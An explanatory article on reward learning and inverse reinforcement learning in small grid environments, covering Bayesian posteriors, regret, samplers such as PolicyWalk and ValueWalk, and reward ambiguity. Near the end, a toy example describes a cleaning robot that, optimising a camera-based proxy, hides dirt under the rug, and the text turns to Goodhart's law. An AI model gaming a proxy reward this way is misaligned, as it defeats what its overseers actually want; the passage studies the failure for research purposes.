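# Exact computation in small tabular environments: what it shows and what it hides about reward learning

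## Reward learning and the small environments used to test it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do or prefer. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing an artificial agent might do, and the agent can then plan to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use reward learning when nobody can write a good rule by hand. Many drivers can demonstrate considerate driving, for example, without being able to put it into numbers.

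Such methods are hard to check because researchers can't observe a person's actual reward function. They therefore often begin in a small artificial environment, where they write the reward function themselves (the true reward), hide it from the learner, generate demonstrations from it and see what the learner recovers. If the environment has few enough states to list, they can also compute the best possible behaviour, how much reward a wrong inference loses and, with some care, how unsure the learner ought to be. These quantities make a small study conclusive. In a large environment, researchers usually can't compute them and rely on approximations that introduce their own errors, so it is an open question how much of a small study's result still holds there.

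### A grid with nine cells

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

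In a simple example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is the top right corner, and there is a puddle in the centre. The states are the nine cells and the actions are the four moves. Every move succeeds, except that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, entering the puddle gives −1, and all other moves give 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

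A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step *t* (counting from zero) multiplied by γᵗ. The path around the edge of the grid takes four moves and gives a reward of 1 on the last, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The path through the centre also takes four moves, but the second gives a reward of −1, so the return falls to −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171.

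The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. The optimal Q-value, Q*, assumes the best possible policy after that first action. In the bottom middle cell, the optimal Q-value is 0.81 for moving right and −0.19 for moving up into the puddle, because the robot gets a penalty of 1 there and then still collects the discounted goal reward.

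Suppose a learner infers a reward with no penalty for the puddle, and its policy sends the robot straight through. Its regret is the return of the best policy under the true reward minus the return of the learned policy under that same reward: 0.729 − (−0.171) = 0.9. But the two routes tie under the learned reward, so the learner could also break the tie in favour of the edge route. Its regret would then be zero, even though its reward is wrong.

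### Copying, inferring and comparing

Imitation learning means learning a policy from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a list of states paired with the right actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. This takes little computation, but Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the training states come from the expert's policy rather than the learner's. One mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no demonstration to follow, and more mistakes follow. In the grid, a demonstrator who always goes up the left side gives the learner no guidance about the bottom right corner.

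Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then plans with it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the main argument for the extra step: the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, and when the environment changes, the agent can compute a new policy from it. If a wall is put across the left side of the grid, the clone keeps walking into it, while an agent that has learned about the goal goes along the bottom. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell, who wrote the first algorithms for IRL, also had a scientific motive: they wanted models of human and animal learning as well as capable agents.

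IRL needs some assumption about how rewards turn into actions. A common one is the Boltzmann demonstrator, who usually picks good actions and sometimes slips, with costly slips rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here *R* is the reward function from which Q* follows. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. For the bottom middle cell the formula gives:

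| Move | Optimal Q-value | Chance at β = 2 | Chance at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, along the edge | 0.81 | 37% | 60% |
| Down, into the wall | 0.73 | 31% | 27% |
| Left, back to the start | 0.66 | 27% | 13% |
| Up, into the puddle | −0.19 | 5% | 0.003% |

Even at β = 10, this demonstrator bumps into the wall about a quarter of the time, because a wasted move reduces the discounted return only slightly when γ is 0.9. Whether real people make such errors is a separate and large question.

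Rewards can also be learned from preferences, where a person looks at two trajectories and says which is better. The standard model has the same form as the Boltzmann demonstrator, with returns in place of Q-values. If *G* is the return, the person prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂)). At β = 2, a person would prefer the dry route to the wet one about 86% of the time. To evaluate this formula for a candidate reward, a computer only has to add up rewards along the two trajectories. The demonstrator formula takes more computation because it uses Q*, which requires solving the whole planning problem for that candidate.

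### From one guess to a distribution

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior, which describes what seemed plausible before any data, multiplies it by the probability of the data under each candidate, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The outcome is the reward posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

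where *D* is the set of demonstrations or preferences.

Suppose the learner is given β = 10 and considers only two rewards for the grid, the true one and one without the puddle, each with a prior probability of one half. The robot's first move out of the corner does not help distinguish the rewards, because all four Q-values there are the same under both. The second move does help. A demonstrator in the bottom middle cell goes right 60% of the time if the puddle is bad and 38% of the time if it is harmless, because moving up is just as good when the puddle is harmless. Observing one move to the right raises the probability that the puddle is bad from 50% to 62%, and observing three raises it to about 80%.

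When the reward in each cell can be any number, the candidates form a continuous space and the choice of prior matters more. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner has no idea what to expect, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goals. They also show that a method can assume a prior without mentioning one. When the expert's policy is optimal and the learner sees all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

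### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The posterior matters more because even a large amount of data doesn't always narrow it to a point. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any expert's behavior. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and when a Boltzmann demonstrator's reliability, β, is unknown, doubling the reward is indistinguishable from doubling β.

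A subtler case is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state, with zero at the goal, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If Φ is 10/9 in the centre of the grid and zero elsewhere, stepping into the puddle carries no penalty and stepping out carries a penalty of 1.11. No demonstration can distinguish this reward from the true one, although a person reading the two reward tables would say they describe different preferences.

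Adding a constant to the reward for every move belongs on the list only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in travel research. In the grid, if the robot gets an extra reward of 1 for each move, it can collect 10 by wandering forever but only 2 by stepping into the goal from the next square, so it will never enter the goal.

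*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the ambiguity exactly for a close relative of the Boltzmann demonstrator, one who maximises return plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential of this kind (on average over next states). The result goes back to econometrics in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave a machine-learning version in 2021. They also showed that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

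Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to other kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. They found that demonstrations from a Boltzmann demonstrator with known β leave the same ambiguity from shaping. The demonstrations also can't reveal whether reward has been moved between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Preferences can reveal more. If a person compares short fragments as well as whole trajectories, and makes errors that follow the Boltzmann model, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. That would distinguish the two puddle rewards, since the person could judge the single step into the water on its own. The errors help because their frequency reveals how far apart the two returns are, which perfect rankings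 would not. The result depends heavily on that exact form of error, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless, but only in the environment where the learning took place. If all the surviving rewards have the same optimal policies there, it makes no difference which of them the agent plans with. This is one reason to score a learner by regret rather than by the distance between its reward table and the true one. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a reward may depend on the next state, data of this kind can leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change. The ambiguity can therefore do damage when a learned reward is transferred to a new environment, which is the use that makes IRL attractive.

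### From a table to a screen

A tabular environment has few enough states and actions that every value fits in a table. An 8 by 8 grid with four moves has 64 states and 256 Q-values, which a computer can calculate from the full model to numerical tolerance. From here on, "exact" means calculated this way. A posterior estimated by sampling is not exact, however careful the sampling, and is called a reference posterior when it serves as the standard of comparison.

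IRL was first developed on problems of about this size. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins with a reward table over a finite set of states and uses linear programming to pick, among all the rewards that fit, one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. According to Shaz-5's re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, one of the paper's test problems was a 5 by 5 grid in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. The paper also covered infinite state spaces and continuous tasks. Ramachandran and Amir ran their experiments on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, but used only 16 states to check whether their posterior was right. At that size they could generate rewards, keep those that led to the same expert trajectory, and compare them with the posterior samples. They show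 the comparison in a pair of scatter plots for two of the states, so the match has to be judged by eye, but even that check would have been hard to do on a large problem.

A video game seen as pixels has too many states for a table. Even a black-and-white screen of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 120 zeros. Most of them never occur in play, but nobody can list those that do. The researcher must instead use function approximation, in which a parameterised function, typically a neural network, replaces the table and computes a value from a numerical description of the state (its features). The network's output for an unfamiliar screen depends on how it generalises from the screens in its training data. Planning also becomes slow and approximate. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimated that a single posterior sample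 by the standard Bayesian method would take more than ten hours of training on an Atari game, and a usable posterior needs thousands of samples.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) covers both sides of this divide. Its method, QVIRL, fits an approximate posterior with a neural network. The first test used 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each, and compared QVIRL with 5,000 samples from a reference posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy under the true reward, QVIRL scored 71, the reference method 75, and AVRIL, an older approximate method, −22. Part of the explanation for AVRIL's score is that it was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state only about half the time.

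On Atari games there was no reference posterior, and the main measure was the game score. AVRIL's weakness was still clear in Pong, where it scored −5 against QVIRL's 20. In Space Invaders it scored 658 against 701, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in the two averages. AVRIL did much worse at predicting the expert's moves in recordings held back from training. This is a warning sign, but it concerns predicted actions, and the experiment could not measure whether either method's uncertainty about the reward was right in Space Invaders.

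## Computing the best policy, the regret and the reward posterior

To score a learned policy on a scale from random to optimal, a researcher needs the returns of the random, learned and optimal policies. In a tabular environment, the researcher can compute all three exactly by solving linear equations. The reward posterior is harder to compute. An exact calculation is possible for a short list of candidate rewards, but when rewards can take any value, the researcher usually has to draw samples and then check them.

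### The value of a fixed policy

Policy evaluation means finding the value of every state under a given policy. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next move plus γ times the expected value of the state where that move ends. Each state contributes one equation of this kind, so there are as many linear equations as unknown values:

$$V = R + \gamma P V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$$

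Here *V* lists the values, *R* lists the expected reward of the policy's next move from each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. The entry of *P* in row *s* and column *s′* is the chance that the policy's move leads from *s* to *s′*. When γ is below 1, the inverse exists and equals the sum *I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …, which gives the agent's expected number of visits to each state, with later visits weighted less.

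In the puddle grid, a robot that picks each of the four moves with equal probability is hard to evaluate by hand, because it can bump into walls and pass through the puddle any number of times. Solving eight equations, one for each cell except the goal, gives its expected return from the start as −0.614, which simulation would approach only slowly.

### Finding the best policy

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. After each evaluation, it calculates the Q-value of every action and switches to a better action wherever there is one. It can stop when no state has a better action, because, as Ramachandran and Amir state, a policy is optimal if and only if its action in every state has the highest Q-value under that policy.

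Suppose the robot's first policy goes right from the start and then up through the puddle, and heads for the goal from everywhere else. Evaluation gives −0.171 for the start and −0.19 for the bottom middle cell. Moving right from the bottom middle cell is worth 0.81, and moving up from the start is worth 0.729, so the policy switches to those actions. The next evaluation finds no better action anywhere, and the procedure ends with the policy that avoids the puddle. An 8 by 8 grid has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but each round produces a strictly better one, so the procedure never repeats a policy. It usually stops after a few rounds, at an exact optimum.

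Value iteration doesn't solve the linear equations. It starts from any table of values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the value of its best action, calculated from the current table. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.95, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 90 sweeps. The error may never reach zero, so the researcher stops at some tolerance and uses the greedy policy, which picks the best action in each state according to the table.

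Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved how much this can cost. If every value is within *e* of the optimal one, the greedy policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

from any state. The argument is short. The greedy policy picks a worse action only if the table overrates what follows that action or underrates what follows the better one. Each error is at most *e*, and it lies one step ahead, so a single mistake costs at most 2γ*e*. The agent may repeat it at every later step, and the discounted total is 2γ*e*/(1 − γ). For *e* = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 that is 0.38, or 38 times the error in the values. At γ = 0.99 it is 1.98.

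Calculating *e* directly requires the optimal values, so Singh and Yee also give a version of the bound that uses δ, the largest change in any value between two successive sweeps. This works because *e* is at most δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, stopping when no value changes by more than 0.01 guarantees only that *e* is at most 0.2 and the loss at most 7.6. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.38, the sweeps must continue until δ is 0.0005.

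The real loss is usually much smaller than the bound. A lecture note, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, describes the bound as quite likely loose, and the puddle grid is an example. In every cell there, the best move beats the next best by at least 0.0729 (apart from exact ties), so values accurate to within 0.04 already give an optimal greedy policy. With that accuracy, the bound still allows a loss of 0.72, nearly everything the robot can earn. In a small environment, the researcher doesn't need to rely on the bound, because one exact evaluation of the greedy policy, followed by the optimality test, shows whether value iteration has found an optimal policy.

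Singh and Yee caution that when the task is to reach a goal and γ is low, a policy that never reaches the goal may lose almost nothing. With γ = 0.1 instead of 0.9, the best route through the puddle grid has a return of 0.001, so a robot that bumps into a wall forever has a regret of 0.001.

### Counting visits instead of values

A third way to plan uses linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are occupancies. The occupancy *u*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, where a visit at step *t* counts as γᵗ. The return of a policy is then the sum of occupancy times reward over all states and actions, or **u**·**r** for short. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the planning problem as

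$$\max_{u \ge 0} \; r^{\top} u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a (I - \gamma P_a^{\top})\, u^a = p_0$$

where *P*ₐ holds the transition probabilities for action *a*, *u*ᵃ holds the occupancies for that action, and *p*₀ gives the chance of starting in each state. The constraint is a piece of bookkeeping: the discounted visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. On the route along the bottom of the puddle grid, the occupancies are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the four moves. Only the last move has a reward, so the return is 0.729.

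An 8 by 8 grid with four moves gives a very small linear program, with 256 unknowns and 64 constraints. In the resulting policy, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is *u*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total occupancy of *s*. If the agent never visits a state, the total is zero and the solution doesn't determine the policy there, but this doesn't affect the return.

A policy's occupancies are convenient for reward learning because they don't depend on the reward. After computing them once, a program can score the policy under thousands of candidate rewards with one dot product each. Brown and colleagues use the same constraints on occupancies to find risk-averse policies.

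Exact occupancies also remove sampling error from an experiment. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the open-source library imitation, uses a 4 by 7 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards the top row. It calculates how often the expert visits each cell during a 40-step episode and fits a reward to those numbers. When the reward is linear in the cell's coordinates, the resulting policy earns 116 on average, against the expert's 325. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the data contained no sampling error. When the reward is a small neural network, the policy earns 325, both with the same data and with ten sampled trajectories.

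The exact and the sampled data led to equally good returns. With exact data, the learned policy's expected visits matched the data to within 0.05 in every cell, but with ten trajectories the largest mismatch was 0.51. The learned reward still looked quite different from the true one. It was almost as high in cells just below the top row as in the top row, because the wind would carry the agent up anyway.

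### Regret, raw and normalised

Calculating regret takes two planning problems and one evaluation. The computer plans with the learned reward to get a policy π̂, plans with the true reward *R* to get the best policy π\*, and then scores both under the true reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \rho(\pi^*, R) - \rho(\hat\pi, R) = (u_{\pi^*} - u_{\hat\pi})^{\top} R$$

where ρ is the expected return. If the learned reward is within η of the true reward for every state and action, no policy's return can differ by more than η/(1 − γ) between the two, so a learner that plans exactly has a regret of at most 2η/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee cover the case where the reward and the values are both approximate. A greedy policy then loses at most 2(γ*e* + η)/(1 − γ), which comes to 0.78 when both errors are 0.01 and γ is 0.95. Exact planning removes the errors in solving for the values, leaving only what the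 wrong reward costs.

Raw regret depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles it, so an average over many random environments mostly reflects those with large rewards. A common remedy is to divide by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

$$\text{Normalised regret} = \frac{\rho(\pi^*, R) - \rho(\hat\pi, R)}{\rho(\pi^*, R) - \rho(\pi_{\text{random}}, R)}$$

The policy through the puddle has a raw regret of 0.9. Dividing this by 1.343, the gap between the best policy (0.729) and the random one (−0.614), gives a normalised regret of 0.67, which doesn't change if all the rewards double. A policy worse than random scores above 1. The ratio becomes unstable when a random policy is nearly optimal, because the denominator is close to zero, so it's safer to report the raw regret as well.

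On the same scale, the reference method in the QVIRL experiments of Bajgar and colleagues had a normalised regret of about 0.25. That method samples the posterior carefully, so most of the loss must come from the data. Five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells, and no calculation can recover the rewards of the rest. For a learner with little data, the regret of a well-computed posterior is therefore a fairer target than zero.

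Regret also depends on where the agent can start, because mistakes in cells it never reaches add no regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this in its test environments. One is a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting cells, which tests whether a learner can concentrate on the part of the grid that matters. Another is an 8 by 8 grid where the agent can start anywhere, so a mistake in any cell adds to the regret.

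### A posterior over two rewards

When the candidate rewards form a short list, the computer can apply Bayes' rule directly. It solves the MDP once for each candidate and computes the probability of the demonstrated actions from the optimal Q-values. It adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because a thousand moves with a probability of 30% each have a joint probability of around 10⁻⁵²³, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

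Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes, and the discount factor is 1 (total costs stay finite because both routes end). The long route costs 3. The short route's only cost comes from crossing a red cell, which costs either 1 or 10. The robot's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the low cost and 0.1 to the high one. The expected cost of the short route is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so without any data the robot should take it.

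Now a person demonstrates the long route once. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1, the probability of that choice is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-1}} = 0.119 \;\text{ if the cell costs 1,} \qquad \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-10}} = 0.999 \;\text{ if it costs 10.}$$

The choice would be a rare slip if the cell were cheap and almost certain if it were expensive. Bayes' rule gives the high cost a probability of

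$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999}{0.1 \times 0.999 + 0.9 \times 0.119} = 0.48$$

and the expected cost of the short route rises to 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 10 = 5.34. The robot should now take the long route. The regrets show what is at stake in each case:

| Route | Regret if the cell costs 1 | Regret if the cell costs 10 | Expected regret before the demonstration | Expected regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
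| Short | 0 | 7 | 0.70 | 3.38 |
| Long | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.04 |

The two routes are equally good in expectation when the high cost has a probability of 2/9, or about 0.22. The demonstration raised the probability from well below that point to well above it, but the low cost remained more likely. A learner that kept only the most probable reward would therefore still assign the cell a cost of 1 and take the short route.

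A single demonstration of the short route would have been much stronger evidence. A demonstrator would almost never choose it if the cell's penalty were 10, so the probability of the high penalty would have dropped from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

After the demonstration of the long route, the robot can also calculate that the short route has a 48% chance of a regret of 7 and a 52% chance of none. A learner can compute this posterior distribution over regret without access to the true reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tracks the same quantity on its grids because the goal is a policy whose regret is small with high probability.

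A theorem by Ramachandran and Amir justifies averaging the two costs before choosing a route. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so the policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore the optimal policy for the posterior mean, and finding it requires solving only one planning problem, however many rewards the posterior covers.

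That policy can differ a good deal from the one that is optimal for the true reward. In the QVIRL experiments, the policy for the posterior mean had an expected return of 112 under the reference posterior, while the policy that was optimal for the true reward had only 64. The scale is set by the true reward, so values above 100 are possible. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the policy optimal for the true reward doesn't avoid cells the expert never visited, which could be bad as far as the learner can tell.

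### Too many rewards to list

Enumerating every candidate reward quickly becomes infeasible as the grid grows. If each cell can have one of three reward levels, nine cells give 19,683 candidates and 16 cells give 43 million. A computer that solved a thousand planning problems a second would need 12 hours for 16 cells and 27 years for 25. An 8 by 8 grid gives 3⁶⁴ candidates, about 3.4 × 10³⁰, although planning for any one of them takes a fraction of a second.

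The length of the list depends on the number of unknown rewards, so a large environment can still have a short list. In another grid from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the goal and the ordinary cells have known rewards, and the learner infers only the penalties for three types of obstacle, each between −100 and 0. Trying every whole number gives 101³ combinations, about a million, which would take 17 minutes at the same speed. The posterior would be exact for that list, but if the true penalty were −3.5, its probability would be split among candidates that are all slightly wrong.

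### PolicyWalk: sampling rewards

When there are too many candidate rewards to list, the usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC takes a long random walk through the space of rewards, designed so that the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of the posterior at two points. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels in this ratio, which avoids a sum over all rewards.

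PolicyWalk, the algorithm from Ramachandran and Amir's original paper, is a random walk over a fine lattice of reward tables. At each step it proposes a neighbouring table and computes that table's posterior probability up to the normalizing constant. If the proposal is more probable than the current table, the walk moves there. If it is half as probable, the walk moves there half the time and otherwise stays put.

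Solving the planning problem for each proposed reward takes the most computation. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this work by keeping the current optimal policy in memory. For each proposal, they solve a linear system to get that policy's Q-values under the new reward, then test whether the policy is still optimal. If it is, those Q-values are also optimal for the new reward. If it isn't, policy iteration starts from the old policy and usually needs only a few rounds, since a small change in the reward rarely changes the optimal policy much. Every step still requires at least a policy evaluation and an optimality test over all states and actions.

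Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the walk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of states *N*. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. Scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy, so they say this is no real restriction. But with β fixed, smaller rewards make the demonstrator's choices closer to random, so the demonstrations contain less information. Raising β to compensate brings back a factor in the bound that grows exponentially with *N*. For 64 states, rewards up to 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is *e* to the power of 2,560. The walk may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee fast convergence for an informative demonstrator, so the samples need checking.

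### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Computing optimal Q-values from a reward requires solving a planning problem, but recovering the reward from those Q-values takes only one step. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. In the puddle grid, where γ = 0.9, moving up from the bottom middle cell has an optimal Q-value of −0.19, and the best action in the centre has a value of 0.9. The reward for the move is therefore −0.19 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −1, which is the puddle's penalty.

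Bajgar and colleagues built ValueWalk on this asymmetry. It walks through tables of Q-values and calculates the rewards along the way. Each proposal takes five operations:

1. Propose a table *Q* with one number for every state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state according to *Q*, and build a matrix *P* whose entries give the chance of going from each state and action to each next state and its best action.
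3. Recover the reward as *R* = (*I* − γ*P*)*Q*.
4. Multiply the prior density of *R* by the determinant of *I* − γ*P*, which corrects for the way the conversion from *Q* to *R* stretches or compresses volumes.
5. Multiply by the probability of the demonstrations, which follows directly from *Q*.

This gives the posterior density up to a constant without solving a planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the rewards collected along the way are valid samples from the reward posterior. The determinant changes only when the best actions change, so the computer can store it between steps. The theory requires the determinant, but leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples in their tests.

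The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose distant points that are still probable. A plain random walk proposes either long jumps, most of which are rejected, or short ones that barely move the sampler. Using the gradient introduces a small approximation, because Bajgar and colleagues replaced the strict choice of the best action in step 2 with a smooth version.

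They compared the speed of three samplers on grids of increasing size. PolicyWalk-HMC still samples rewards and solves planning problems, but it has the better sampler, so including it helps separate the effects of the two improvements. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, a unit that accounts for successive samples being similar and so carrying less information than independent ones.

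| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, HMC alone makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards gives a further 24-fold speedup. A reference posterior of 5,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk two weeks and ValueWalk about an hour. The comparison covers only three sizes of one kind of grid, so the small change between the last two sizes in ValueWalk's row is weak evidence about larger environments.

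ValueWalk needs as many unknown rewards as unknown values. If rewards depend only on the state, an 8 by 8 grid has 64 rewards but 256 Q-values, and almost any table of Q-values would imply a reward that varies with the action. Bajgar and colleagues sample the 64 state values instead in this case. This doesn't work for a grid where only three obstacle penalties are unknown. That may be one reason why *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk in an environment with a few shared rewards, and the faster ValueWalk where every state had its own reward.

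### Checking the samples

A random walk starts somewhere arbitrary and may take a long time to forget it. The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them using a statistic called R-hat:

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}\,W + \frac{1}{n}B}{W}}$$

Here *n* is the length of each chain, *W* is the average variance within a chain, and *B*/*n* is the variance of the chains' means. If all the chains have sampled the same distribution, their means nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. If one chain has settled around a penalty of 1 for the red cell and another around 10, each with a variance of 1, R-hat is about 6.4 and neither chain is usable. In the nine-cell test of ValueWalk and PolicyWalk-HMC, 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps brought R-hat to 1.01 or less for every reward. Plain PolicyWalk took a million samples because its successive samples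 were much more alike.

R-hat can't detect a region that every chain has missed. If both chains had settled around a cost of 1, R-hat would also have been close to 1. This is a risk here because Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as typically having several peaks. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also compared the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, which move through different spaces. A standard statistical test found no significant difference for any of the nine rewards.

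This is better evidence than R-hat alone, but it covers only one reward at a time, and the rewards in that grid were closely linked. The expert always headed for a corner where the episode ended, either because the corner had a positive reward or because the other cells had negative ones and the expert wanted to get out. The samples contained both explanations, and the corner's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too. Two samplers could agree on each reward separately and still disagree about these combinations.

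In simulation, the researcher knows the true rewards and can also use them to test the posterior. If the rewards are drawn from the learner's prior and the demonstrator behaves as the learner assumes, 90% intervals from the exact posterior contain the true reward 90% of the time on average. In the QVIRL paper's 100 random grids, ValueWalk's intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The shortfall is small, but it shows that a posterior used as the standard for other methods can have errors too.

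The number of samples needed depends on the question. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collected 200 at each stage and generally thinned them to 50 to make neighbouring samples less alike. With 50 independent samples, an estimate of a 10% probability has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the worst 5% of rewards consists of only two or three samples. With 5,000 independent samples, the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

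In the two-route example, 50 samples would estimate the 48% chance of a high cost to within about 7 points. That is accurate enough when the decision changes at 22%. If the decision changed at 45%, 50 samples would lead to the wrong route about a third of the time, while enumeration would always lead to the right one.

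## Finding counterexamples and locating the source of an error

Exact calculation is most useful when a researcher needs to rule out other explanations for a bad result, whether to refute a claim that a method always works or to find which part of a method caused its regret.

### One small environment can refute a general claim

A learned reward is rarely exactly right, so an agent that plans with it is optimising a proxy for the true reward. A very small example shows that a proxy can agree fairly well with the true reward and still not be worth optimising as hard as possible.

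Suppose a cleaning robot chooses once between doing nothing, mopping the floor and sweeping the dirt under the rug. The owner wants a clean floor, but the robot's reward comes from a camera that detects visible dirt, and mopping leaves a few streaks.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mop the floor | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hide the dirt | 0 | 1 |

If the robot chooses like a Boltzmann demonstrator, but with the proxy reward in place of the Q-value, β controls how strongly it optimises the proxy. At β = 0 it mops a third of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.33. The expected true reward rises to 0.42 at β = 2, then falls to 0.27 at β = 10 and to below 0.01 at β = 50, because the robot then almost always hides the dirt.

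When researchers train a neural network on a proxy and the true score falls, possible explanations include unstable training and an optimiser that settled on a poor policy. Neither applies to the robot, because each of its policies comes directly from a formula and anyone can check the arithmetic.

One failure is enough to refute a claim about all MDPs, however small the example. A designer could also get the same failure in an environment with a million states by putting the robot's choice at the end. But a counterexample has to meet every condition of the claim. If the claim covered only proxies that rank the three actions correctly, the robot example wouldn't refute it, because the camera ranks hiding the dirt above mopping. The example also doesn't show how often such failures occur.

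### Why optimising harder can make things worse

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their explanation uses occupancies, the discounted visit counts from the linear program. The occupancies of all possible policies form a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and each reward has a direction in which the return rises fastest.

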